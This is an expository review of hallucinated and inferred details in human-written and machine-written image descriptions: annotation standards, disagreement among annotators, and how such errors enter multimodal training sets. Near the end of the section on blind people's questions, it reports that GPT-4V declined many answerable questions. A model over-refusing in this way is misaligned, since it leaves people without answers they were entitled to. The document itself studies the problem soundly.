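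An instruction not to speculate is less promising, because it works only on guesses that people recognize as guesses. Someone who mistakes a row of folders for books believes they are reporting what they see. In another of Loftus's experiments, students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class and then answered a question that mentioned either four or twelve demonstrators. A week later, she urged everyone to answer from memory and not to make inferences. Students whose question had mentioned twelve recalled an average of 8.85 demonstrators, and those whose question had mentioned four recalled 6.40. The instruction didn't remove the effect of the question. It may have reduced it, but the experiment had no group without the instruction for comparison.

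Annotators have an advantage over these students because they can check the photograph. The near-perfect counts in *CounterCount* suggest that the instruction "look at the ground beside her and say what is there" would work better than "do not speculate", at least for things that are clearly visible. It would not help with a question like "What is he waiting for?" It makes more sense to change that question or let the writer answer that he may not be waiting. Instructions also could not have taught the American worker to recognize the Tuileries, though they could have allowed "a park with an obelisk" as an answer.

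## When does an inference from a photograph count as an error?

The American worker's caption called the obelisk in the Tuileries the Washington Monument, which is wrong under any standard. "A baker is selling bread" is harder to judge, because it may well be true but the photo doesn't prove it. Whether such a claim counts as an error depends on the standard, and researchers have used at least three.

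### Three standards applied to one answer

Under a strict standard, any claim that can't be verified from the image is an error unless the writer hedges it. Mickus and colleagues come close to this standard in their annotation rules, but they allow an inference that has enough visible support. They instructed annotators to accept "He looks sad because he lost his job" if the photo showed clear signs of it, such as a termination notice and office belongings being packed into a box.

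Under a middle standard, a likely but unproven claim is a minor fault. In THumB, a scheme for rating captions, a caption with such a claim can still score 4 out of 5.

Under a permissive standard, a reasonable guess is not an error if the request called for interpretation. For example, someone who asks why a woman is standing behind a table of bread wants a reason, which a photo can rarely establish with certainty.

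The constructed answer about the bread stall was "A baker is selling bread she baked this morning at a farmers' market to raise money for a school, with a cash box beside her." The woman and the bread count as visible under every standard, but the standards differ on most of the other claims.

| Claims | Strict | Middle | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a baker, the bread is for sale, the place is a farmers' market | Three errors | Three minor faults | Accepted |
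| She baked the bread herself, and did so this morning | Two errors | Two minor faults | Accepted |
| The money will go to a school | Error | Error, because nothing makes a school likely | Accepted, though a poor guess |
| There is a cash box beside her | Error | Error | Error |

The same sentence therefore contains seven errors, two errors and five minor faults, or one error, depending on the standard. The cash box is the only detail that counts as an error under every standard, because the photo contradicts it.

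Whether a permissive reader accepts an inference also depends on the request. Someone asked "What is happening in this picture?" can reasonably guess that the bread is for sale, but it is less clear that they should guess when the woman baked it. "List the objects in this picture" does not call for interpretation, so a permissive reader would have no more reason than a strict one to accept the mention of the school.

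### Entailed, neutral or contradicted

A three-way test from research on language shows where the standards differ. *Visual Entailment* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to images as a task for AI models. A statement is entailed if it is definitely true given the image, contradicted if it is definitely false, and neutral if the image doesn't contain enough information to decide. *VEglue* (2024), a paper on testing such models, gives the example of a picture of a girl and a boy. "A girl and a boy are waiting for their father" is neutral because nothing in the picture shows that they are waiting, or for whom.

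The bread-stall answer has two entailed claims, six neutral claims and one contradicted claim. Under all three standards, the contradicted claim counts as an error and the entailed claims do not, so the standards differ only on the neutral claims.

Deciding whether a claim is neutral requires looking at the image. Xie and colleagues built their dataset from an older one in which people had compared statements with Flickr30K captions. They replaced each caption with its photo and kept the old labels, but a photo usually shows more than a single caption mentions. For *e-ViL* (2021), people judged the neutral statements again while looking at the photo, and 39% of the labels changed to entailed or contradicted. So a detail missing from someone else's caption is not necessarily a guess.

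*e-SNLI-VE* (2020) describes an earlier correction of the same dataset, in which three workers relabelled each neutral statement. If they chose three different labels, the statement counted as too ambiguous for the task. This is a sensible way to build a test with one right answer per item, but it leaves out the statements where people disagree most about what a photo shows.

### How people disagree about the same photograph

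Riedler and colleagues studied those disagreements with 225 statements that were neutral against a caption. With the photo in view, earlier annotators had labelled a third of the statements entailed, a third neutral and a third contradicted. The 21 new annotators, most of them master's students, gave a label, a confidence score and a short reason for each judgment. Five of them judged each statement, first against the caption and later against the photo.

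| Votes for the three labels | Statements, with the caption | Statements, with the photo |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0–0 | 105 | 92 |
| 4–1–0 | 68 | 68 |
| 3–2–0 | 39 | 46 |
| 3–1–1 | 9 | 11 |
| 2–2–1 | 4 | 8 |

Disagreement was lower with the photo than with the caption alone for 63 statements and higher for 85, but the overall difference was small enough to be due to chance. With the photo, at least four of the five annotators agreed on 160 statements, or 71%. Agreement on ordinary captions is probably higher, because Riedler and colleagues chose statements from a group that was likely to cause disagreement.

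One photo shows a dog playing with a football, and the annotators judged the statement that the dog is happy. Two called it entailed, because a dog at play is most likely happy. Three called it neutral, because it is hard to say whether a dog is happy. They disagreed only about how much proof the word "happy" needs, which is also what the strict and more lenient standards disagree about.

Another statement was "A hunter is posing with his dog". All five annotators chose neutral when they read the caption, which mentioned only a man, a gun and a dog. When they saw the photo, two chose contradicted because the man was clearly shooting and not posing. One chose entailed because the man was hunting and the dog was doing what hunting dogs do, and two stayed with neutral. Some of the annotators were judging different parts of the sentence, so splitting it into propositions would probably have removed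 some of the disagreement.

Annotators' judgments also depended on what they knew. Shown a photo of two snarling black dogs, some annotators accepted that the dogs were pitbulls, some said they were not, and one couldn't tell.

Other annotators seem to have understood the labels differently. One called a statement neutral after reading the caption because the people "could be in Colorado", but after seeing the photo treated the lack of evidence for Colorado as a contradiction. Another called a statement about a girl contradicted because her parents were not in the photo, though they may have been just outside the frame. Better instructions could prevent mistakes like these, but annotators still would not know whether the dog is happy.

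When the new majority disagreed with an earlier label of entailed or contradicted, it usually chose neutral. This happened to 17 of the 75 statements first called entailed and 11 of the 75 first called contradicted. Direct moves between entailed and contradicted were rare. People therefore disagree mainly about whether a photo gives enough evidence, and seldom about which way the evidence points.

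### Can you see a person's age?

Even the distinction between seeing and inferring is uncertain. For *Face2Text*, Gatt, Tanti and colleagues (2018) collected 1,400 volunteer-written descriptions of 400 close-up photos of public figures. One description says that a serious-looking man is "struggling with an administrative problem". Another is the single word "criminal".

Nine members of the research team then answered yes-or-no questions about 20 of the descriptions. Gatt and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.87 for whether a description mentioned emotion, 0.71 for whether it mentioned physical attributes, and only 0.48 for whether it contained something inferred from outside the image. When the annotators discussed this afterwards, they found that some of them counted age as a physical attribute,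 because it is visible in a face, while others counted it as an inference.

Twenty descriptions is a small sample, but the participants were colleagues on the same project, and crowd workers who had never met would hardly do better. Gatt and colleagues concluded that "inference" needs a more precise definition.

A definition would have to say which inferences are safe enough to count as seeing. Every standard counts "There is a woman" as visible, yet it relies on judging age and gender from appearance. Identifying the bread is also an inference, since it could be painted plaster. Nobody would call either claim a hallucination, so even the strict standard has to allow some inference.

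Detailed rules don't entirely settle when an inference counts as an error. Mickus and colleagues gave their annotators worked examples, a briefing and a shared list of answered questions. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) analysed the resulting annotations of machine-written answers and found that, depending on the language, 80% to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of three annotators. This overstates the disagreement about what is false, because annotators who spot the same error may mark longer or shorter stretches of text. But Ehsan and colleagues also found that annotators had marked some correct inferences about where a photo was taken as errors, apparently because no sign in the picture named the place.

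### Asking for a guess

In *HL Dataset*, Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2023) took the permissive approach and explicitly asked people for their interpretations. For each of 14,997 COCO images showing at least one person, they asked where the picture was taken, what the person was doing, and why. Three annotators answered each question, producing 134,973 answers of about six words each.

The instructions were nearly the reverse of Flickr30K's. Writers could give their "personal interpretation using your knowledge or common sense", and were to give their best guess when unsure. They were also told to avoid "I think", "I suppose" and "Maybe", and not to offer alternatives. For one image, a COCO caption describes a woman and a boy sitting in the snow outside a cabin. In the new answers, they are at a ski resort, relaxing after a round of skiing, and they want to have a good time together.

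A separate group of readers then rated how likely each answer was, given the image, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.47 and the median was 5. Answers to the "why" question scored lowest by a small margin and varied most in wording and meaning. Cafagna and colleagues explain that a still image doesn't show what happened before or after, or what the person intends, so writers have to rely on their own expectations.

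Some questions about places were also hard. For one photo, "in the restaurant" and "in the entrance of the library" both scored 1, and "outside a library" scored 3.

The high average is good evidence that most of these guesses were widely shared, but much weaker evidence that they were true, because a stereotype that writers and readers share will also score well. For example, a reader might find it quite likely that the bald man in image 8063007 is the blond woman's boss. Screening also kept only readers whose scores agreed reasonably well with those of trained participants, which may have excluded some who doubted the usual guesses.

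Another weakness of the format was that it required a reason for every photo, even when there was none worth giving. For a photo of a man sitting on a toilet, the recorded reason is "doing it just for fun".

### What each side gets right

Cafagna and colleagues support allowing inference by pointing out that people find it easy and natural to describe a picture by its scene and action, as in "people having a picnic", and not only by its objects. Leaving out all inference can also make a description less useful. Gatt and colleagues mention forensic work, where somebody has to identify a face from a description, and a description without the person's age would be of little use. Likewise, if the correct locations that annotators marked as errors had been left out, a reader who wanted to know where a photo was taken would have lost the right answer. But none of these researchers tested whether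 answers with inferences served readers better, so this side of the argument rests on examples and common sense.

The case against leaving inferences unmarked is strongest when the answers become training data, because the model then learns to imitate the guesses too. Cafagna and colleagues had a language model merge the three answers for each photo into one caption, then trained image-captioning models on the merged captions. Before this training, a model called GIT described one photo as "two girls looking at their cell phones". Afterwards, it wrote that they were reading a text message outside on the street, "waiting for their friend". One chosen example can't show how often this happens, but the friend is the kind of detail that a strict reader worries about, and the caption doesn't mark it as a guess.

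The instruction to avoid "I think" also weakens the claim that such answers are natural. Cafagna and colleagues suggest that the answers they collected are more human-like than object-centred captions because the content was unrestricted. But they did restrict how writers could express doubt, and people readily express it when allowed to, as in the robot-image pilot by Lukin and colleagues. The guesses in the HL Dataset may be the ones people naturally make, but they are worded with certainty partly because of the instructions.

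### Does hedging settle the dispute?

Much of the disagreement over likely guesses is about wording, and hedging nearly resolves it. "She may be a baker selling bread at a farmers' market" keeps the interpretation that a permissive reader wants, and a strict reader can accept it because it doesn't present the guess as a fact.

A rule that excused every hedged claim would be too generous, though. "There may be a cash box beside her" is wrong, since anyone can see that there isn't one. The photo doesn't contradict "Perhaps she is raising money for a school", but the sentence misleads by suggesting that something in the photo points to a school. This is why Mickus and colleagues told annotators in their guidelines to judge the claim without the hedge.

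*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a machine-written answer that describes a protest banner and makes two hedged guesses. None of the three annotators marked the guess that the mathematical symbols on the banner "might suggest a critical stance". All three marked the word "positive" in the guess that a yellow smiley face was "potentially symbolizing positive values or demands", and all three also marked "smiley" as a misdescription. The second guess seems to have counted as an error, despite the hedge, because it rested on a misreading of the face.

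Hedging, like an instruction not to speculate, works only when writers recognize that they are guessing. Writers also cannot hedge every inference. An answer that described "what may be a woman standing behind what looks like bread" would be too cautious to be useful, and readers would struggle to pick out the doubts that matter.

People disagree about which inferences a writer may make, and if hedged inferences are allowed, they will also disagree about which ones need a hedge. It helps if the writer also gives the evidence, as in "Her apron and the loaves suggest that she is a baker, but the photo doesn't show who baked the bread." Readers who think an apron is weak evidence can then discount the guess.

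## How often do human-written answers contain invented details?

Searches of the captioning literature found no audit of invented details in a large set of human-written, image-grounded instruction answers, although one may exist elsewhere. The available figures come from short captions, long descriptions and one set of 600 answers to blind people's questions. In one count, 22% of short human captions contained a factual error of some kind. No comparable figure exists for longer texts, because researchers have mostly asked people which of two descriptions is more accurate.

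The human-written answers that Mickus and colleagues collected can't fill this gap, because their writers made the mistakes on purpose.

### Short captions

*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the THumB rating scheme and applied it to 500 COCO photos. Each photo had four machine-written captions and one human caption, picked at random from COCO's five. Four of the paper's authors did all the scoring, without knowing where a caption came from. For each caption, one of them gave a score from 1 to 5 for precision, meaning how well the content matches the photo, and a separate score for how much of the important content it covers. Another then checked the scores and changed them where necessary.

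Kappa for precision was 0.86, but the checker could see the first person's score, so this high figure mainly reflects how rarely the checker objected. Two people scoring separately would probably have agreed less.

Human captions averaged 4.82 for precision, against 4.54 for VinVL-large, the best model in the comparison. But the human score isn't representative of ordinary COCO captions, because Kasai and colleagues wanted to measure how well people do with reasonable effort. For 13% of the photos, they replaced a human caption that would have scored below 4 overall with another one. They attribute the poor captions to careless workers, who often added words like "very nice" or "cute", probably to reach COCO's eight-word minimum. This is some evidence that minimum lengths lower quality, but the padding they describe consists of opinions, not invented objects.

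The paper describes the spread of precision scores as similar for people and models. The overall score is the average of precision and coverage, minus any penalties, so a caption with an overall score of at least 4 must have scored at least 3 for precision. If every human caption scored at least 4 overall after the replacements, the average precision score implies that between 9% and 18% of them lost at least one point for precision.

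THumB doesn't count invented details, because a caption can also lose a point for other errors. One person lost a point for calling a red suitcase pink, and three models lost a point for putting a plate of pasta on a table that wasn't in the photo. Two captions by people, "Woman selling doughnuts" and "A table set for a traditional Thanksgiving dinner", got full marks, although a strict reader could call the sale a guess about purpose and the holiday a guess about the event. THumB's scores therefore may not reflect some of the unwarranted inferences that van Miltenburg collected.

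In *Models See Hallucinations*, Liu and Wan (2023) mainly studied machine-written video captions, but they also checked captions for 200 COCO photos. They counted a caption as faulty if any part of it contradicted the photo or described something not in it. The table gives their results for people and for three of the five models.

| Writer | Captions with a factual error | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
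| People | 22% | 3.7% |
| OFA-huge | 20.5% | 3.1% |
| VinVL | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| BUTD | 34.5% | 9.3% |

In both papers, people rank above VinVL, and VinVL ranks above BUTD, which Kasai and colleagues call Up-Down. OFA-huge did slightly better than people, by three captions out of 200, but that difference could easily be chance.

The 22% figure is the closest estimate of a natural error rate for short captions. It is higher than the range for THumB, perhaps because the human captions were not screened (Liu and Wan mention no screening). Because the sample had only 200 captions, the true rate could be about six percentage points higher or lower. The figure also covers every kind of factual error, including wrong colours and counts, and Liu and Wan don't say how many of the human errors were inventions. The share of wrong words works out at only one or two per faulty caption, so most of the errors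 were small.

### Why length matters

A COCO caption has about ten words, enough to name two or three things and say what they are doing. The writer chooses what to mention and can leave out anything doubtful. COCO also instructed workers to leave out unimportant details, what a person might say, and what might have happened before or after the photo. *Building a Precise Video Language* supports the point about caption length.

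*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reviews several collections of video captions. It reports no major problem with hallucinated content in one human-written collection and attributes this to the captions' brevity, since most have fewer than ten words.

Length could matter a lot if errors built up at the rate Liu and Wan found, with a 22% chance of at least one error in every ten words. The describers' answers to blind people's questions average 41 words, and at that rate about 64% of answers that long would contain an error. For 136-word descriptions, the figure would be 97%.

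These are illustrations, not estimates. People who write long descriptions often have more training and time than caption writers, and someone may review their work. But the later claims in a long answer may be less reliable, as later items were in Steyvers and Hemmer's memory experiment.

### Long descriptions

Scoring long texts is difficult. For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) first asked annotators to score single descriptions from 1 to 5, but the annotators agreed too little. The researchers then showed annotators two descriptions of the same photo and asked which was better. Such comparisons are easier, but they don't directly show how many errors either description contains.

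*DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024) is one of the main collections of long human-written descriptions, with about 15,000 photos and an average of 136 words per description. It also reports a more direct check, though this was designed to test image generators. A language model turned descriptions into simple questions about single details, and people answered the questions while looking at an image. To show the best score a generator could be expected to reach, people also answered the questions for the original photos, and they confirmed 91.7% of the details.

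The other 8.3% may not all be errors in the descriptions, because the language model may have misunderstood a sentence or the people answering may have missed something in the photo. The check covered only 100 samples, and Onoe and colleagues don't draw an error rate from it. An automatic count finds about 49 details in the average description, including 18 objects and 11 or 12 spatial relationships, so an 8.3% error rate would mean about four errors in each. Before release, Onoe and colleagues also reviewed suspicious descriptions and had annotators rewrite faulty ones, so even a reliable rate would apply only to the corrected text.

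DOCCI also contains unsupported details that come from the photographer's notes, not from writers' mistakes. Annotators received these notes for many of the photos, for instance to explain that some marks were dinosaur tracks. A detail taken from a note may be true even if the picture doesn't show it, but it is still unsupported for a model that sees only the picture.

In *ImageInWords*, Garg, Burns and colleagues (2024) compared their descriptions with those in DOCCI and in DCI, an earlier collection of long human-written descriptions. For ImageInWords, a model wrote a first draft, and several people corrected and extended it in turn. The instructions limited them to details they could work out from what was visible. Raters then compared two descriptions of each photo, one from ImageInWords, and judged which was better on hallucinations and four other qualities. Each comparison took 15 to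 20 minutes.

| Compared with | ImageInWords better | No difference | Other description better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI (112 photos) | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| DOCCI (100 photos) | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| GPT-4V (100 photos) | 65% | 29% | 6% |

A rater is unlikely to judge a description worse on hallucinations without thinking it contains at least one. If raters used the scale as intended, nearly half of these DCI and DOCCI descriptions contained something a rater thought was false or unsupported. The true share could be higher, because "no difference" may mean that both descriptions had errors. Garg and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and a rater's objection isn't proof of an error. Still, the estimate fits poorly with Onoe and colleagues' statement that DOCCI descriptions rarely include incorrect information.

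### Do people invent less than models?

In 2024, descriptions written or edited by people still seemed to be more accurate than GPT-4V's. In the comparison above, raters preferred the edited ImageInWords descriptions to GPT-4V's about ten times as often as the reverse. Onoe and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they compared DOCCI descriptions with GPT-4V's on 100 photos. Raters saw no difference in accuracy 59% of the time, and otherwise they favoured the human descriptions. In both cases, the people who built the dataset also ran the comparison.

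By early 2025 this advantage was no longer clear. Cheng and colleagues compared DOCCI's human descriptions with those of 14 models, collecting 6,522 judgments between October 2024 and February 2025. The judges, graduate students in language processing, did not know which model or person had written each description. GPT-4o matched or beat the human writers, but most models with downloadable weights did worse.

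This doesn't show that GPT-4o invented less. The judges had to penalize hallucinations strictly, but their single verdict also covered how informative each description was. Cheng and colleagues report that the human writers sometimes overlooked details that GPT-4o included, so GPT-4o may have won some comparisons by covering more. In one of their examples, a human description beat a different model's on accuracy. The model described a kitten reaching for a stick in a dog's mouth, while the person correctly described the kitten leaping at the dog's face.

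Models have improved greatly since February 2025, and none of these comparisons includes a model from 2026. The comparisons therefore can't establish whether people still invent fewer details than the best models.

### Answers to blind people's questions

The long answers that Huh and colleagues collected from describers are closer to instruction data than captions are, because each one responds to a question. By majority vote, crowd workers had marked 230 of the 600 questions as unanswerable.

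| Crowd workers' majority | Describer answered | Describer declined |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable (370 questions) | 309 | 61 |
| Unanswerable (230 questions) | 99 | 131 |

The describers and the crowd agreed on 440 of the 600 questions, or 73%. The paper's text gives 52%, but its results table also gives 73%.

The 99 answers to "unanswerable" questions are not necessarily inventions. The describers spent more than six times as long on each question as the crowd workers, who averaged 36 seconds, and may have seen more. In many of these cases, a few crowd workers had also given an answer but were outvoted. When one blind person asked which spices were in a cabinet, some crowd workers called the question unanswerable, while others listed celery salt and oregano. The describer named both, added black pepper and a tea bag, and said that other jars had no visible label.

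Sometimes the crowd's answer looks more doubtful than the describer's refusal. When asked for the brand of a pair of shoes in a blurry photo, several crowd workers wrote Keds and several wrote Vans, so at least one group must have been wrong. The question still counted as answerable. The describer wrote that the brand label wasn't visible.

An answer counted as declining may also contain a guess. Huh and colleagues used GPT-4 to label each sentence, and counted an answer as declining if at least one sentence said the writer couldn't answer. Of the describers' answers to unanswerable questions, 62% contained a direct answer and 56% contained such a sentence, so at least 18% contained both. Including both may be good practice if the writer hedges the guess, but these percentages don't show whether the guess was right.

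The researchers did not check every claim in the answers. The describer called the car in one photo a Chrysler, while Gemini labeled it a Chevrolet Cavalier and GPT-4V described it as appearing to be a Chevrolet Corvette. At least two of the three were wrong, but the researchers didn't report which.

In an automatic comparison with the crowd's short answers, the describers scored 0.60 for accuracy and GPT-4V scored 0.68. The crowd's answers aren't always reliable, so the describers' score doesn't mean that 40% of their answers were wrong. In one case the crowd called a bedsheet yellow and the describer called it soft orange, which may be a difference in wording more than in fact. Mistakes in the reference answers also affect scores for models. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) reports that 3 of 150 machine-written sentences classed as contradicted were correct and conflicted only with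 the reference text.

GPT-4V declined to answer more often than the describers did. It declined 82% of the questions that the crowd had marked unanswerable, compared with 57% for the describers and 14% for Gemini. It also declined about a quarter of the answerable questions, while the describers declined about a sixth. Declining more often reduces the opportunities to invent details, but it also means more people go without an answer they could have had.

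### What readers notice

Huh and colleagues also asked 20 sighted and 20 blind or low-vision people to rate answers by the describers, GPT-4V and Gemini. Sighted people who could see the image rated Gemini's answers significantly lower for correctness than the describers' and GPT-4V's, and said that Gemini's contained wrong information. This suggests that the describers made fewer or less serious errors than Gemini, but a three-point rating of a whole answer doesn't measure how many details the writer invented.

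Blind and low-vision people couldn't check the answers against the image, so they rated how plausible the answers seemed. The average rating was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ratings were high for all three sources, including Gemini. In interviews, they said that extensive detail made an answer seem more correct and that expressions of uncertainty affected their trust. They trusted Gemini's answers, even though they were short, because fewer of them contained expressions of uncertainty.

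In a separate survey, eight blind or low-vision people also rated the describers' long answers as more plausible than the crowd's short ones, by 2.68 to 2.38 out of 3. The higher rating may well have been deserved. But an invented detail also makes an answer longer and more specific, and if it isn't hedged, a reader who can't see the photo may trust the answer more because of it.

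## How do invented details get into training sets?

An invented detail can enter a training set when developers give human captions to a language model that can't see the picture and ask it to write training data, as many do. Like the blind and low-vision readers who tended to trust detailed answers, the model can't check the captions against the photo. Developers may also use a person's answer unchanged, copy it from an older dataset, or let it influence preference data. Some "human" answers come from workers who pasted them from a chatbot.

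What happens to a detail depends on the route, as the cash box and the school in the constructed bread-stall answer illustrate.

### The answer as written

In the simplest case, someone writes the bread-stall answer and developers fine-tune a model on it, with the cash box and the school left in. Only a reviewer who has the photo could stop this. The reviewer can see that there is no box on the ground beside the woman, but can't tell from the photo whether the money goes to a school.

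Captions can also enter training sets this way. For LLaVA's first training stage, Liu and colleagues took 595,000 image-text pairs from an existing collection, added a request for a brief description to each image, and used the original caption as the answer. They didn't rely on this method for their main fine-tuning data because such records lack variety and reasoning; they didn't give caption errors as a reason. They used GPT-4 to generate the main data instead, and trained the model on each record three times, including any invented details.

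### Captions in place of the picture

GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's main data from human captions and a list of object positions. Liu and colleagues annotated only a few examples by hand for each of three types of data: conversations, detailed descriptions and questions that call for reasoning. In their example of a car and suitcases, GPT-4 mentioned a trip that appeared in only one of the five captions. It also wrote that the three people "are all working together" to pack, although captions and positions can't show whether one of them was only standing nearby.

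For conversations, GPT-4 was instructed to generate only questions with definite answers. Answers could be checked only against the text, so this rule protects less than it seems to. If a caption mentions a cash box beside a woman, "What is beside the woman?" has a definite answer even if the caption's writer invented the box.

The table shows what a text-only model could write if the bread-stall answer served as a caption. These records are constructed too.

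| Type of record | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | What is beside the woman? | A cash box |
| Conversation | Why is she selling bread? | To raise money for a school |
| Description | Describe the image in detail | A baker stands behind a table of fresh loaves with a cash box at her side, raising money for a school |
| Reasoning | How can customers support the school? | They can buy a loaf and put their money in the box beside her |

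The cash box and the school now each appear in three records. The last request presupposes the school, so a model trained on that record also learns to accept the assumption. Four accurate captions of the same photo would not prevent this, because omitting the cash box from a caption doesn't rule it out. The object positions wouldn't help either, since COCO's object types don't include cash boxes.

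For LRV-Instruction, their replacement for such data, Liu, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4 more information about each image. They used Visual Genome, where each image typically has 21 marked regions with captions. They limited answers to 30 words to discourage additions, and removed questions about facial expressions because the region captions don't describe them. This was sensible, as GPT-4 could only have guessed the answers. But a short answer can still contain a guess about purpose. In their own example, GPT-4 writes that a baby elephant stands behind an adult, "possibly seeking protection". The guess is hedged, but none of the region captions printed with the example mentions it.

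Experts rejected 15% of the answers in a sample. If that rate holds across the whole dataset of 400,000, about 60,000 answers are unacceptable. Liu, Lin and colleagues considered the data usable anyway because most answers had the right form.

Captions can also introduce errors by leaving things out. LRV-Instruction includes requests about things that are supposedly absent from the image. GPT-4 wrote these requests from the captions, so if the captions left out a real object, GPT-4 could have treated it as absent.

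*Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) tries to stop the language model from adding anything. Its method, CAP2QA, prompts a text-only GPT model with the rule "Any content should be included by the given context". Applied to about 617,000 COCO captions, it produced 873,631 question-answer pairs, about seven per photo. The rule should exclude the customers in the last row of the table, who aren't in the caption, but it would allow the cash box and the school, which are.

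CAP2QA treats human-annotated captions as "verified contents". It constrains the machine-written text but has no step that compares the human captions with the photos. In Liu and Wan's sample, 22% of human COCO captions contained a factual error.

Two smaller rules make human errors harder to notice. The model is not allowed to write answers like "not specified in the caption", so the data contain few examples of admitting that information is missing. A filter removes phrases such as "according to the caption", which would have shown later readers that the claim came from a caption and not from the picture.

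The restriction seems to reduce inventions by the language model. After training on CAP2QA's data, a model named absent objects in 9% of its answers, compared with 76% after training on LLaVA's. Part of this difference may come from length, since CAP2QA's answers average about 5 words and LLaVA's about 61.

### Old answers in new mixtures

Developers rarely build a training set from scratch. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, started with 98,000 of LLaVA's machine-written conversations. The researchers worried that some conversations didn't match their images and that an automatic filter couldn't easily find them, so they added data based on human annotations.

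| Added source | Form | Records |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2.0 | Yes-or-no questions | 83,000 |
| A-OKVQA | Multiple-choice questions | 16,000 |
| Flickr30K | Captions linked to parts of the image | 23,000 |

These additions make up 55% of the mixture. They improved benchmark results, and people who have seen the image should make fewer gross mistakes than a model that hasn't. But Flickr30K also contains the caption van Miltenburg found about a boss scolding a worker. Sun and colleagues call their additions high-quality human annotations and don't describe any check for such guesses. Adding them replaced some of the risk of details invented by a model with a risk of details invented by people.

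Some training mixtures filter old answers by vote. VQA v2.0 has several answers to each question, and Deitke and colleagues trained their Molmo models only on the most common one. If one worker in ten had answered "Why is she there?" with "raising money for a school", this filter would have removed that answer, but it would have kept "selling bread" if most of the workers had made that guess.

Reuse also makes corrections harder to pass on. If someone deletes the cash box from the original caption, the correction won't reach a mixture that copied the caption years ago, or the question-answer pairs that a language model wrote from it. Those pairs may not contain the original sentence, so searching for that sentence could miss them.

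### Preferences, and captions used as facts

Preference data can spread details that a model invented. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000, each made by a crowd worker choosing between two answers from a model. They asked the workers to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider which was more helpful only if the two tied.

Suppose one answer is "A woman is standing behind a table of bread" and the other is the bread-stall sentence. A worker who notices that there is no cash box in the photo will choose the first. One who doesn't notice may call the answers a tie and then choose the second because it gives more information. A tie would be even more likely if the second answer mentioned the school but not the cash box, since the photo doesn't contradict the school. The order of the questions therefore helps most with errors that workers can see.

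Sun and colleagues report that models trained on human preferences often become wordier. Users and automatic judges may favour longer answers, but these tend to contain more hallucinations, so the researchers penalised length. One of their showcase answers suggests that hallucinations remained a problem. Asked where a photo was taken, the trained model named the George Bush Intercontinental Airport in Houston, which the paper presents as an example of greater helpfulness. The reference answer mentions only a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas". Houston has two large airports, so the sign alone doesn't identify which one it is, though the photo may contain some other clue.

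In the same project, Sun and colleagues also used captions to help their reward model detect hallucinations, which they found it sometimes missed. They gave the model text to compare the answers with, under the heading "Factual Information". For most COCO photos this text was the five human captions, and for questions from A-OKVQA it was three written explanations of the answer.

Adding captions is a reasonable remedy for a reward model that interprets images poorly, because most of what the captions describe is accurate. But if one caption mentions a cash box that isn't in the photo, it favors every answer that mentions the cash box over an answer that says only bread is on display. In fine-tuning, the false caption would have been one example among many, but here it helps determine the score of whatever the model writes about that photo. The reward model also receives the image and could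 in principle use it to discount the caption, but Sun and colleagues added the captions because the reward model couldn't always rely on the image.

Using five captions per photo makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. If 22% of captions contain an error and the errors are independent, 71% of photos would have at least one faulty caption. The true figure is probably lower, since errors are likely to cluster on difficult photos.

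Some questions came with a fixed answer, and training penalized any other answer. If the recorded answer to "Is she selling bread?" is "yes", a model is penalized for answering that the photo doesn't show whether she is.

### Machine text under a worker's name

A worker can upload the bread-stall photo to a chatbot and submit its reply. Any invented cash box in that reply comes from the chatbot, but the dataset will list it as human-written. Asking several workers also becomes a weaker safeguard, because three who use the same chatbot may all mention the same cash box, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

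No study found for this section measured how often workers use language models to describe images, but two studies estimated how often they use them to summarize text. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize abstracts. Using keystrokes and a program that classifies text as human or synthetic, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reported about 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use the models and making them harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut use by about half.

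The newest measurement is far lower. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues examined the chat histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and also worked on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. They matched these histories with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. The researchers detected no increase over time.

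This is better evidence than the earlier estimates, because the researchers could see the conversations instead of inferring AI use from a worker's style. The figure may still be too low, since three quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month, and the study didn't include those histories. It also covers all kinds of studies, many of which need only a few clicks, whereas summarizing text is a task chatbots are good at, so both results can be right.

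Writing a long description of a photo is probably more like summarizing than answering a typical survey. Assistance was also more common in submissions that took longer and paid more, as detailed descriptions tend to. The 1% figure is therefore a poor guide to the rate in image-grounded instruction data, while the older 30% figure comes from a task chosen partly because it suits language models. The rate for photo descriptions could fall between these two figures or outside that range.

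The average rate of AI assistance may matter less to a dataset than which workers use it. Sehgal and colleagues found that 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. If one such worker writes thousands of answers for a dataset, it could contain many assisted answers even if the average rate is low. Researchers don't seem to catch these workers by refusing to pay them. They approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same rate as for unassisted ones. The approved submissions included all 60 assisted ones for which the instructions were known to forbid AI.

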